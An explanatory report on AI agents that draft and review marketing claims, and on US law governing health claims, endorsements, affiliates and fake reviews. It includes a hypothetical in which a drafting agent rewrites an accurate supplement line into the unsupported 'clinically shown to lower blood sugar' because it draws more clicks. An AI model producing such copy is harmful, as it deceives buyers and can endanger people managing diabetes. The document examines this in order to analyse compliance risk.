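# AI agents as both producers and checkers of marketing claims

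## Who writes and who checks marketing claims

A marketing claim is a statement about a product that a buyer could take as fact. Advertisers make express claims outright, such as "lowers blood sugar in 30 days." An implied claim comes from the advertisement as a whole rather than from any single sentence. For example, a photograph of a bottle of capsules next to a woman shutting her glucose meter in a drawer suggests that the capsules can replace diabetes care. Companies now use AI to help write claims and to help decide whether they may run, and sometimes the same AI does both.

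The producer of a marketing claim writes it, and the checker decides whether it may run. Either can be a person, a firm or an AI system, including an AI agent. An agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A chatbot asked for an advertisement returns some text, while an agent might read last month's sales figures, write fifteen headlines, drop the ones that are too long and load the rest into an advertising account.

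Checkers apply different tests, so a claim can pass one and fail the rest. One checker may assess whether a claim is true, another whether it is lawful, and another whether it fits a platform's policy or a company's style guide. In the United States, whether a claim is lawful depends partly on the evidence the seller had before making it.

A checker can also miss an unlawful claim or raise a false alarm by flagging a lawful one. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unlawful, and flags 80 of the unlawful claims and 45 of the 900 lawful ones. Its miss rate is 20 percent (20 of 100) and its false-alarm rate is 5 percent (45 of 900). Making the checker stricter will usually reduce misses but add false alarms. Most of the harm from misses falls on buyers. False alarms cost the seller and anyone else who earns money when the advertisement runs.

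A checker has a conflict of interest when it, or whoever controls it, gains from approving a doubtful claim. Even a scrupulous reviewer has one if they earn a bonus on sales. By contrast, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the United Kingdom, neither writes the ads nor sells the space. According to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*, the regulator's staff use AI to search large volumes of online advertising for possible breaches, and human experts make the judgments.

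### Four arrangements

An advertiser can use AI to both draft and review its copy. In January, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) described how one of its marketers, Austin Lau, writes Google search ads with the company's own model, Claude. Lau supplies campaign data, keywords and existing copy, and Claude drafts headlines against written instructions on brand tone, product accuracy and Google's format. Lau then refines the headlines through repeated exchanges with Claude, and a person reviews the file before upload.

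Anthropic's lawyers built a second Claude tool, which holds the legal team's past guidance. Marketers paste in a draft, and the tool flags overstated claims and doubtful statistics, rates each problem as low, medium or high risk, and suggests a fix before the draft goes to a lawyer. Anthropic's guide *Claude for the legal industry* (May 2026) reports that turnaround fell from two or three days to 24 hours. Lawyers still read every blog post. Anthropic gives no figures for what the tool misses.

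Other firms are building checkers of this kind. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes one from a research group at the bank Capital One. The system first narrows a list of several hundred requirements to those most relevant to a draft. It then tests the draft against each one and returns true or false, with a reason. In the paper's example, the checker has to connect a draft offering a checking account with no monthly fee for six months to a rule requiring the advertiser to give the date on which a waived fee takes effect. The researchers have in mind a tool that gives feedback directly to the people creating the copy, which would make checking part of drafting.

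Google also combines these roles, since it sells advertising space, supplies AI for making ads and polices the ads. Advertisers already use its AI agent, Ads Advisor, for creative ideas. On April 21, 2026, Google announced that the agent would also flag policy violations, guide the advertiser to a fix and confirm the fix before any appeal. The new functions were not yet live that day, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads Advisor can now fix policy violations before campaigns go down* (2026).

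Google's Gemini models help decide which ads to block. According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, including about 88 million under its healthcare and medicines policy. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 5.1 billion. The increase could come from more bad ads, better detection or both.

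Google also reports that it stopped over 99 percent of those 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them. The 8.3 billion includes only ads that Google caught, so the miss rate can't be calculated from this figure. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* nevertheless describes the 99 percent as a share of all policy-violating ads, which would imply a miss rate below 1 percent. If 1,000 ads broke the rules and Google caught 500 of them, 495 before display, it could report 99 percent while missing half. On false alarms, Google reports that incorrect suspensions of advertisers fell by 80 percent in 2025. That is good news for honest sellers, but Google doesn't give the number of incorrect suspensions, so readers can't work out how often they happen.

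Many sellers have outsiders write claims for them. Affiliates, for example, are outside marketers who earn a commission from a seller for each sale or lead they bring in. The affiliate produces the claims, and the seller, or the network that recruited the affiliate, checks them. The *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), from the American law firm Venable, advises sellers to set the terms on which affiliates earn commission, monitor their marketing and be ready to terminate those who do not comply. A seller that follows this advice is policing people whose sales it profits from. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2 million YouTube videos from nearly 540,000 creators over ten years and found that affiliate links were widespread and that most videos fell short of the disclosure standards of the Federal Trade Commission, the main American regulator of advertising.

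In April 2026, Medvi, an American company that markets weight-loss drugs online, was in a dispute over who had produced marketing claims for its drugs. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, told the *New York Times* that he had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI services to build the company, which had two full-time employees, according to Drug Discovery and Development. In February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had warned Medvi about a website, Medvi.io, that falsely suggested the agency had approved certain drugs. Gallagher responded that an affiliate ran the site and that Medvi had made the affiliate remove the material. *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, by Harrison Dupré, gives two reasons to doubt this. The site had earlier listed Medvi's own help address without mentioning an affiliate, and Medvi's main site had carried the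 same AI-generated pictures of drug bottles. Medvi did not answer questions about who the affiliate was. Whoever ran the site, the correction came after the FDA's warning.

Finally, a vendor can put a single model behind both its writing product and its compliance product. Adobe's GenStudio for Performance Marketing comes close, according to a security overview from March (Adobe, 2026). A user picks a template and types a prompt. GenStudio sends these to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, which returns four versions of the copy. GenStudio then sends the versions to Azure OpenAI with the customer's brand guidelines and receives a percentage score for how closely the copy follows them. A human colleague approves the draft or returns it for revision.

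Adobe does not specify whether the same model handles both requests, and the score measures how well a draft fits the brand, not whether its claims are true. According to Adobe's *Brand governance*, the scoring also draws on "high-performing benchmarks," so part of the score may depend on how closely a draft resembles ads that did well. To check the claims themselves, customers can connect GenStudio to outside compliance systems that hold approved language. A company can also have AI both write and check its copy without buying Adobe's product. At Anthropic, for example, Claude helps marketers write copy and gives it the first review.

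### An invented seller

A single company can be in all four arrangements at once. Larkmoor, an invented example, sells a capsule for people worried about their blood sugar. It has one small study of the capsule's main ingredient and no trial of the capsule itself. A drafting agent writes its ads, emails and product pages. A reviewing agent reads each draft and approves it, rejects it or passes it to the one employee who handles compliance. Both agents run on the same vendor's model, and the marketing director writes the instructions for both. Fifty affiliates publish reviews and comparison articles for a commission on each sale, and the reviewing agent scans their pages once a week. Larkmoor also has an account on a large ad platform, which uses AI both to offer rewrites of its headlines and to decide whether its ads may run.

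Suppose the drafting agent starts from the accurate line "contains an ingredient studied for its effect on blood sugar." It tries shorter versions, and "clinically shown to lower blood sugar" draws more clicks. Nobody has tested the capsule, so the shorter line claims more than Larkmoor knows. The reviewing agent may catch the problem. If it does not, an affiliate may change the line again, to "lower your blood sugar without medication," and the platform's check may be the only one left before a person with diabetes sees the claim.

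Real sellers of health products have worked at a much larger scale. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, investigated the Lithuanian company Kilo grupė with six partner organizations. Kilo and the companies around it sell diet apps, supplements and devices. The reporters found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts, inauthentic customer reviews, and ads running through more than 90 Facebook pages that featured fake doctors, scientists and influencers. Between June 2025 and June 2026, Facebook's owner, Meta, showed the ads in their sample more than 400 million times in the European Union. Kilo reported revenue of €404.3 million for 2025 and spent more than €200 million on marketing. Meta declined to comment on the record and pointed to its advertising standards. People can invent doctors without AI, so a case like this can't show how much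 AI adds.

### The argument in five premises

The argument against having the same party write and check claims is that more false claims reach buyers. If a seller drafts *N* claims, a share *f* of them are false, and the checker misses a share *m* of the false ones, then *N* × *f* × *m* false claims get through. If Larkmoor drafted 1,000 claims, 10 percent were false, and the checker missed 20 percent of those, 20 false claims would reach buyers. Combining the roles does harm if it raises any of the three numbers.

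It could also lower them. An automated check that takes seconds can cover every headline, while a lawyer might have had time for only a few. A writer who sees a warning while drafting may also never submit the false version. The argument therefore depends on all of the following premises, each of which is open to dispute.

1. **Pressure to sell makes AI-written copy less truthful.** An agent that adjusts its copy to clicks and sales may drift toward whatever sells, true or not. But a firm can give the agent rules on accuracy along with the sales data, as Anthropic does, and it takes experiments to find out whether such rules hold under pressure.

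2. **Automated checks miss some violations.** Hardly anyone would deny this as it stands. The disagreement is over how many they miss, on which kinds of claim, and whether human reviewers facing the same volume would do better.

3. **When producer and checker are alike, their mistakes coincide.** The two premises above would hold even if a stranger did the checking; this one concerns the joining itself. A model that misreads Larkmoor's study as proof about the capsule may write the false line and then approve it for the same reason. One reply is that checking is a different task from writing, and that the same model, with new instructions and the study in front of it, can catch what it got wrong the first time.

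4. **Whoever owns the check sets its strictness with revenue in mind.** Rhode Island makes an accusation of this kind in a lawsuit it filed against Meta on October 22, 2026. The state alleges that Meta charged some suspected fraudsters higher prices instead of blocking them, and that its AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. The complaint draws on *Reuters* reporting about internal Meta documents, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, explains. Meta has called that reporting selective, and its spokesperson said that the company fights fraud because its users do not want such content. If that is right, the owner of a check has commercial reasons to be strict as well as reasons to be lax.

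5. **Liability to outsiders does not correct any of this.** Courts and regulators can make a false claim cost more than it earns. Rhode Island is asking for civil penalties, money back for consumers and the return of Meta's profits from the ads, and a firm that expected such a bill every time would have good reason to pay for a strict checker. Defenders of the premise answer that cases arrive years late or not at all, that the law may shield the platform, and that a seller can always point to an affiliate.

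## When a health claim counts as deceptive

Whether a health advertisement is deceptive under American law depends on what buyers take it to mean and what evidence the seller had before running it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this law, and its staff explain how it applies to supplements, foods, nonprescription drugs, medical devices and health apps in the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022). The guidance is not law, and an advertiser who follows it can still lose a case. It draws on more than 200 health cases that the FTC had settled or litigated since 1998.

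### The test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Section 12 prohibits false advertisements for foods, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics, and Section 15 defines a false advertisement as one that is misleading in a material respect. The FTC treats an ad as deceptive if it contains a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably.

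Judge Srinivasan (2015), in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, described how the agency applies this test. It first identifies the claims the ad conveys. It then decides whether those claims are false, misleading or unsubstantiated (made without adequate evidence). Finally, it decides whether they are material, meaning they would matter to someone deciding whether to buy.

POM Wonderful, the company in that case, had promoted pomegranate juice and supplements as protection against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. One of its magazine ads showed an intravenous tube running through a bottle of juice, with the headline "Life support." In the text, the company said that the juice's antioxidants fight free radicals that can cause heart disease, and told readers to drink eight ounces a day. None of these lines states outright that the juice prevents heart disease, but the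 administrative law judge who first heard the case concluded that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take the ad to mean that it prevents the disease or lowers the risk. The full Commission and the appeals court accepted that reading.

The FTC calls the overall message of an ad its net impression. The product's name, the pictures and the charts contribute to it, along with the words. An ad for a weight-loss product that shows doctors in white coats, microscopes and a stack of medical journals probably conveys that the product is clinically proven, even if no sentence says so.

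In past cases, the Commission has found 10 to 22 percent of consumers to be enough for a "significant minority." If five out of six readers take "supports healthy blood sugar" to be about staying well, and the sixth takes it to be about treating diabetes, the seller needs evidence for both readings. An AI checker that tests only the most likely meaning of an ad would be applying the wrong standard, even if it identified that meaning correctly.

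The FTC also considers how an ad's target audience would understand it. The guidance gives the example of terminally ill consumers, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. A line about blood sugar might therefore convey something different in a running magazine than in an email to people who have bought glucose test strips.

The advertiser's intentions matter much less. POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, argued that the FTC had not shown he knew the ads were misleading. The court replied that the FTC need not prove knowledge when it seeks only an order to stop. By the same reasoning, Larkmoor, the invented supplement seller, could not avoid such an order by pointing out that nobody had read what its drafting agent wrote.

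Even experienced readers disagree about implied claims. The FTC's complaint against POM covered 43 ads and promotional items. The administrative law judge found implied disease claims in 19 of them, while four of the five commissioners found false or misleading claims in 36. The fifth commissioner would have found fewer. Because the judge and the majority differed on 17 items, anyone measuring how often a checker misses an implied claim has to decide whose reading counts as correct.

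An ad can also deceive by leaving something out. The guidance describes nasal strips that reduce the sound of snoring but do nothing for sleep apnea, a dangerous condition that often causes snoring. Even though the seller has good evidence for the snoring claim, the ad would be deceptive without a clear notice that the strips do not treat apnea. But a notice does not prevent deception if it contradicts the ad's claim. If an ad promises that an herb will treat diabetes and the seller lacks adequate evidence, the ad is deceptive even if it prominently states that the product is not intended to treat any disease. According to the guidance, writing that a product "may" work or "helps" is not enough either.

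### The evidence a seller must hold

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before it makes a claim. If Larkmoor advertises in March that its capsule lowers blood sugar but completes its first good trial in October, the March ad was unlawful even if the trial shows that the capsule works. A checker that only tests whether a claim is true could therefore approve an unlawful ad.

How much evidence the seller needs depends on the type of product and claim, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For health claims, the standard is "competent and reliable scientific evidence." This means tests or studies that qualified experts have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The quality and amount of evidence must also be sufficient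 to show that the claim is true in light of all the relevant research.

In most cases, the FTC staff expect randomized controlled trials in people. Researchers assign participants by chance to take either the product or something else, ideally a placebo, and compare the two groups. Where possible, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is in which group. The researchers should set their questions and measures in advance, and the difference between the groups should be statistically significant and large enough to matter for health. Animal and test-tube studies can support a claim but can't establish it without human trials, and customer testimonials can never establish a claim.

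Many studies that sound impressive fail these requirements. In one of the guidance's examples, 200 people with osteoarthritis take part in a well-designed 90-day trial of a protein shake. Those who drink the shake improve significantly from the first day to the last. But the placebo group improves too, and the difference between the groups is not significant, so the trial doesn't support the claim.

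In another example, a company tests a brain stimulation device on people with depression using eight different measures, and one of the eight shows a benefit. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a useless device has a 5 percent chance of passing any single test. If the eight measures were independent, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. A checker shown only the successful measure could not tell that the other seven showed no benefit.

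Even when a trial is sound, the seller has to check that it used the same ingredients, at the same dose, in people like those who will see the ad. In *FTC v. Wellness Support Network*, a case about a diabetes supplement, a federal court accepted an expert's view that trials should test the product's own formula and dosage, because the ingredients might affect one another. By that expert's standard, Larkmoor's small study of one ingredient could not support any claim that the capsule treats diabetes.

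### One trial or two

POM did have studies, and the dispute over them shows how much it can matter which ones a seller mentions. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliated firm had spent more than $35 million on pomegranate research. In one study, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank concentrated juice every day for a year while nine others drank none. A measure of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30 percent in the patients who drank juice and rose by 9 percent in the others. Two larger randomized, placebo-controlled trials followed, with 73 and 289 patients, and neither found a significant difference on that measure. POM kept advertising the 30 percent figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009, without mentioning the later trials.

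In 2013 the FTC ordered POM to stop making any disease claims unless it had at least two randomized controlled trials to support them. POM argued that requiring even one trial was too much to ask of a food company, partly because it is hard to make a convincing placebo for a fruit. The court upheld the requirement of one trial, noting that POM had already run placebo-controlled trials of its juice.

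The court struck down the blanket requirement of two trials. Under the First Amendment, a restriction on advertising needs a reasonable fit with the government's purpose, which here was to prevent deception. Judge Srinivasan accepted that two trials are more reliable than one, but noted that three would be more reliable still. Even if a single large, well-run trial convinced every expert in the field, the order would have kept POM from telling the public about it.

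The FTC wanted a second trial because one result may be due to chance or to an unusual group of patients, and because POM had a record of misrepresenting research. It also pointed to earlier orders that required two trials. The court found that the leading cases behind those orders concerned comparisons between painkillers, where results are harder to trust because pain is subjective. The FTC's own experts had testified that heart disease claims needed two trials, but that one could be enough for the claims about prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC can still demand two trials where it can justify them, but a checker can't apply a fixed number to every disease claim, because the number depends on the disease and on what its specialists would accept.

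A seller with weaker evidence can claim less. The court noted that an advertiser may describe research that falls short of a randomized trial if it discloses the limitations effectively. POM had called some of its studies "promising," "initial" or "preliminary." The Commission thought these words did little to correct the impression its ads gave, and that some made the research sound better.

In its 2022 guidance, the FTC's staff expects randomized trials for health benefits generally, but it sets no fixed number of trials. It also accepts high-quality observational studies when experts accept them and a trial is not feasible, as with a nutrient that might protect eyesight over decades. The law firm Kelley Drye therefore overstates the change in its critique, *Misguided*, when it objects that the guidance drops the flexible standard of the 1998 version and treats randomized trials as the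 only acceptable evidence for any health benefit. But the firm has a point about milder claims. In POM's case, the Commission required trials for specific disease claims and declined to decide what general health claims need. The staff supports its broader position by citing rulings on weight loss and gray hair.

### Disease claims and body-function claims

A disease claim promises to treat, cure or prevent an illness. A claim about how a product affects the normal functions of a healthy body is officially called a structure/function claim. "Treats diabetes" is a disease claim, and "supports healthy blood sugar" is normally a structure/function claim.

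The difference matters most to the FDA, which has primary responsibility for product labels, while the FTC has it for advertising. Under a 1994 law on dietary supplements, a seller may put a structure/function claim on a label without the FDA's approval. The seller must notify the agency, have evidence for the claim, and print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A supplement sold with a claim to treat a disease generally counts as a drug, and a new drug needs FDA approval before it can be sold. The two agencies' responsibilities overlap online, because a web page where people can buy a supplement is both advertising and labeling.

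The FTC asks what consumers understand a health claim to mean and whether the seller can support that meaning. The term "structure/function" has no legal significance for the agency. Its guidance describes an ad for a supplement called "Cold Away" that promises to boost the immune system and maintain a healthy nose and throat through the winter, with pictures of people sneezing. The wording is about normal function, but the ad probably conveys that the product prevents colds. According to the guidance, the text would probably convey this even without the name and pictures. An AI checker instructed to allow structure/function wording and block disease wording would pass the ad.

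### Recent cases

The guidance still appears to be in force. The FTC's announcement of it was on the agency's website in February 2026, and there has been no sign of a withdrawal since. The agency may have become more flexible about the evidence its settlements require. In July 2025 it settled with NextMed, a telehealth company accused of making unsubstantiated weight-loss claims, among other things. The case was the first with a health-claim count under the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* describes the order's evidence requirement as less prescriptive than those in earlier orders.

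Health claims must still be backed by competent and reliable scientific evidence, as a 2026 FTC case against the supplement company TruHeight shows. TruHeight claimed its products would help children and teenagers grow taller. One advertising line, quoted by LexBlog, was "The Only Supplement Clinically Proven to Help Height Growth." The FTC alleged in April that the company lacked the required evidence for its height claims. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend most of it once the company and its two principals pay $750,000, because they can't afford the full amount. The order also bars them from making health claims for the covered products without evidence that meets the same standard.

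According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*, the complaint against TruHeight also described fake social media profiles that posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. These comments raise questions about fake endorsements, which have separate rules. The case against the height claims rested on the lack of evidence, and would have been the same whether a person or a machine had written the claims.

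The FDA has meanwhile focused on telehealth companies that sell compounded versions of weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA does not approve. In September 2025 it warned one of them, Hims, that its claims implied its products were the same as an approved drug. Hims replied that its website said compounded treatments were not FDA-approved, according to PBS News' *FDA takes aim at telehealth companies for promoting unofficial weight loss drug*. The dispute was thus about whether a true statement in one place corrects an impression the marketing creates elsewhere.

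The February 2026 warning to Medvi, described earlier, was one of about 30 listed by Moon, Alkire and Close. In another, *Join Josie* (2026), the FDA also objected to false or misleading website claims about compounded drugs. The agency sent 25 more warnings in June. Some of the companies warned in June had said their products contained clinically studied ingredients or came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy," according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

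AI played a larger part in Medvi's pictures. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* quotes a *New York Times* report that the company's first website used before-and-after weight-loss photos from around the web "with the faces changed." The *Times* also reported that Medvi had stopped using AI-fabricated photos of clients, but Futurism's *AI Drug Marketer Medvi Responds* disputes this. Before-and-after photos are themselves an efficacy claim, because viewers will assume the product caused the change. Drug Discovery and Development reported that 35 state attorneys general complained to Meta in December 2025 about AI-generated photos of this kind in weight-loss ads.

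### Six versions of one claim

The table applies the rules above to six versions of Larkmoor's blood sugar claim. The evidence column is an estimate, since the exact requirement would depend on what diabetes experts said.

| Version | What buyers may take from it | Evidence needed | What a checker that sees only the text would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Contains an ingredient studied for its effect on blood sugar" | The studies found a benefit, and the capsule provides it | Successful trials at the capsule's dose, and probably a trial of the capsule itself | What the study found, and how much of the ingredient the capsule contains |
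| "Supports healthy blood sugar" | The capsule helps keep normal blood sugar normal; for some readers, it helps with diabetes | A trial of the capsule in healthy people and, for the second reading, one in people with diabetes | The product's name, the audience and whether any trial exists |
| "Clinically shown to lower blood sugar" | Scientists have proved that the capsule works | A trial of the capsule that would satisfy experts in the field | That Larkmoor's only study was of one ingredient |
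| "Lower your blood sugar without medication" | The capsule can replace diabetes drugs | A trial showing that people with diabetes can control their blood sugar on the capsule alone | Whether such a trial exists, and whether the page is aimed at people who take those drugs |
| "Reverses diabetes" | The disease goes away and stays away | At least one strong trial of lasting remission, as well as FDA approval to sell the capsule as a drug | Whether the trial and the approval exist |
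| "Supports healthy blood sugar," beside a discarded insulin pen | People who take the capsule can stop using insulin | A trial showing that insulin users can stop safely, as well as FDA approval | The picture, and with it the main claim |

The first version, which Larkmoor's drafting agent started from, may be deceptive even though every word of it is true. The guidance includes a similar example, a sports drink advertised as having a "clinically tested ingredient" for blood flow and endurance. The phrase implies that the tests were successful and that the drink will provide the benefit. The agent's later rewording, "clinically shown to lower blood sugar," made the problem worse, but a checker would already have been wrong to treat the original line as a safe baseline.

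"Reverses diabetes" is the boldest of the six and probably the easiest to catch. It explicitly promises to end a disease, so a simple list of banned phrases would stop it. The version with the insulin pen could do as much harm, because stopping insulin can be fatal for a person with type 1 diabetes. Its text is identical to the second version's, so a checker that receives only the text has to give both ads the same verdict. In the guidance's closest example, a marketer claims that an ointment maintains "joint health and mobility" and shows pictures of an elderly woman using a walker and then dancing with her husband. Together, the pictures and text probably convey that the ointment dramatically improves arthritis.

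Letting the checker see the whole ad would deal with the pen. It would not deal with the missing trial.

### Checking the wording and checking the evidence

Suppose 100 companies run the same ad, which says "clinically shown to lower blood sugar," but only 30 of them have a good trial of their product. A checker that sees only the ad must treat all 100 alike, so it will either miss 70 violations or raise 30 false alarms. A more capable model would do no better, because whether each ad is lawful depends on the company's trial evidence, which isn't in the ad.

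Checking a health claim means comparing it with the evidence. The checker needs the complete ad, the audience, the product's formula and dose, and full, dated study reports. FTC staff warn advertisers against relying on abstracts, which rarely show whether a study had a proper control group or tested a comparable product. They also encourage sellers to consult an independent expert in the field. An AI checker might do part of this work, but only if someone gives it these materials.

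A checker without the file can still pick out the claims that need evidence, notice a disclaimer that contradicts the headline, and stop promises of results that no supplement could produce. The Capital One system described earlier compares drafts with written requirements, which is a sensible way to find a missing date or fee. Deciding whether a study supports a claim is a different task, and a good score on one task is little evidence of a good score on the other.

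The file also has to include studies that don't support the seller's claim. If POM had given a checker only its study of 19 patients, the checker could have confirmed that the 30 percent figure was in the report and that a journal had published it. It might have objected to the study's size. But it could not have known about the two larger trials that found no benefit, because POM would have decided what to include.

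## Who is answerable for endorsements, reviews and affiliate claims

A seller that withholds an unfavorable study can mislead its endorsers as well as its customers. In one example in the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a drug company pays a dermatologist to post about an acne treatment. After seeing a study with no apparent flaws, the dermatologist writes that the treatment is "clinically proven" to work. The company has withheld a larger, better controlled study that found no significant improvement. The company is liable for the deceptive claim, but the dermatologist is not, because they had no reason to know it was deceptive. If the company had instead provided a study with serious flaws, both would be liable, because a dermatologist should have spotted the flaws.

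The FTC uses its Endorsement Guides (16 CFR Part 255) to explain how the ban on deceptive practices applies when a seller's message seems to come from someone else. They interpret the law and carry no penalties of their own, so to act against someone who ignores them, the FTC must show that the conduct violated Section 5 of the FTC Act. A separate rule on consumer reviews and testimonials does carry civil penalties.

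### Who counts as an endorser

An endorsement is an advertising message that buyers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. It does not matter who wrote the words. If a well-known actor hosts an infomercial and calls an exercise machine the most effective she has tried, she is endorsing it, even if she is reading from a script. An announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson is not an endorser, and neither are two shoppers discussing detergent in an obviously fictional supermarket scene.

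An endorser doesn't have to exist. Under the revised definition, an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution." In *Advertising and Marketing 2025*, the lawyer Katelyn Patton (2025) reads this as covering fabricated endorsers, including those made with AI. An invented doctor who recommends a supplement is therefore an endorser, even though the doctor can't be sued.

Customers who praise a product of their own accord are not endorsers, because their only connection to the seller is the purchase. They become endorsers if the seller features their review on its homepage, or if they belong to a program that sends out free products for review.

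### Honest opinions and real experience

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. If the ad says or implies that the endorser uses the product, they must have been using it when they gave the endorsement, and the seller needs good reason to believe they still do. A seller also cannot use an endorser to make a claim that the seller could not lawfully make itself. A health claim made through a customer's story must meet the same evidence requirements as any other health claim.

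A customer's success story usually conveys that the product works and that buyers can generally expect a similar result. If a woman in an ad says, "I lost 50 pounds in 6 months," and most customers lose far less, the seller should clearly state the typical result. Adding "Results not typical" is unlikely to be enough. The FTC tested ads with that disclaimer and with a longer, stronger one, and neither did enough to stop people from taking the results as representative. Advertising an average loss of 15 pounds would also mislead if a few extreme cases had pulled the mean up to 15 while the median was 8.

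Experts must also have the qualifications the ad implies and must have examined the product as thoroughly as others in their field would need to. For example, someone described only as a doctor in a hearing aid ad should have substantial experience with hearing, unless the ad makes the limits of their expertise clear.

### Material connections

A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller that could change how buyers weigh the endorsement. It is usually payment, but free products, family relationships and the chance of a prize can also count. The seller or endorser must disclose the connection if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. Television viewers expect a physician in a commercial to receive a fee, but probably not a percentage of sales. A blogger who reviews coffee makers and earns commission through links should disclose that in the reviews, even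 if the manufacturers have no say in the content.

The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous," which means hard for ordinary people to miss and easy for them to understand. Online, it should be unavoidable. A notice on an influencer's profile page fails this test because people can read the post without seeing it. A notice that appears only after a click on "more" also fails, as does small white text shown for five seconds over a busy image. If the ad targets older people, the FTC considers whether older people, including those with poor sight or hearing, would notice the disclosure.

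A manufacturer that offers customers $20 each for positive reviews is deceiving readers even if every review discloses the money, because customers are paid only if they praise the product. An AI agent checking a post can see whether it contains a disclosure, but can't tell from the post alone whether anyone paid for it.

### Advertiser, endorser and intermediary

The seller, the endorser and any intermediaries can each be liable for the same endorsement, on different grounds. The seller is answerable for misleading or unsupported statements made through its endorsers, even when the endorser has done nothing wrong. Endorsers may be liable when they say something they know or should know is deceptive, or when they make claims that go beyond their own experience. Advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers and similar intermediaries may be liable for endorsements they help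 create or spread if they know or should know they are deceptive.

The FTC gives the example of a skin care company that pays an influencer to review a body lotion. The company says nothing about skin conditions, but the influencer believes the lotion cleared up their eczema and tells followers that it "cures eczema." The influencer is liable for making a medical claim without a reasonable basis. The company is also liable if it lacks evidence for the claim, even though it never asked the influencer to make it.

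This arrangement gives endorsers a reason to check the claims they make. A real dermatologist has a license, a reputation and some legal exposure, and may refuse to read a line the study does not support, while an AI-generated one reads whatever the seller writes. Sellers can also avoid a refusal by using a real doctor's name without asking. In the Kilo grupė investigation described earlier, Silverman and partner reporters found real physicians' names used without their consent, alongside invented ones. The seller's liability is the same in all these cases, but when the endorser is invented or never asked, one fewer person can object before the ad runs.

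### What the reviews rule bans

The penalties are in the FTC's *Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (16 CFR Part 465), which took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans six practices:

- creating, selling, buying or spreading fake or false consumer reviews, as well as false consumer or celebrity testimonials
- paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews and testimonials by company insiders who do not clearly disclose their position
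- review websites that a company controls but presents as independent
- suppressing reviews
- misusing fake signs of social media influence, such as bought followers

The standard of fault under the first ban depends on what the business does. According to the law-firm analysis *Dissecting the New FTC Final Rule That Regulates Fake Reviews and More*, a business may not write or sell a review that misrepresents the reviewer or their experience. A business that buys or spreads false reviews breaks the rule if it should have known they were false. The FTC is more lenient about honest mistakes over influence, and does not intend to pursue a retailer that unknowingly hires an influencer with fake followers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024).

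Anyone who knowingly violates the rule faces civil penalties, which were up to $51,744 per violation when it took effect, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). If each fake review counted as one violation, 100 of them could cost a seller nearly $5.2 million. Patton notes that the rule covers AI-generated reviews falsely presented as coming from a real person.

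In December 2025 the FTC sent companies warning letters about the rule. Its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* gives a company five business days to identify the person in charge of its review policies and describe how it will comply. The agency was already pursuing fake testimonials for health products. Its July 2025 case against NextMed, described earlier, also involved fake before-and-after photos and testimonials from people who were not customers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Health Care Marketing Enforcement*.

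### An avatar that lost ten pounds

Suppose a weight-loss company runs a selfie-style video in which an AI-generated young woman says, "I lost ten pounds in a month." Marketers already use synthetic people to provoke sympathy. In *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, Dupré (2026) reported on TikTok images of crying AI-generated women promoting apps that include trackers for users of weight-loss drugs.

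The avatar is an endorser because she appears to be a person describing her own experience. That experience is false. A vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, said in August 2026 that a virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product." MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) includes the comment and mentions a *New York Times* report that found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements.

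It is harder to say whether a label would make the ad lawful. The Guides allow a seller to use people who are not actual customers if it clearly says so, and a viewer who understands that the woman is artificial can't believe that she lost weight. But *AI-Generated Advertising*, by the American law firm Loeb & Loeb, points out that a video in this style looks just like an ordinary customer's post. Viewers may still believe that a real customer had the experience, especially if the label is in fine print. The firm found no case directly on point. The closest it found was an FTC settlement over media hosts who described their experience with an electronic product they had never used.

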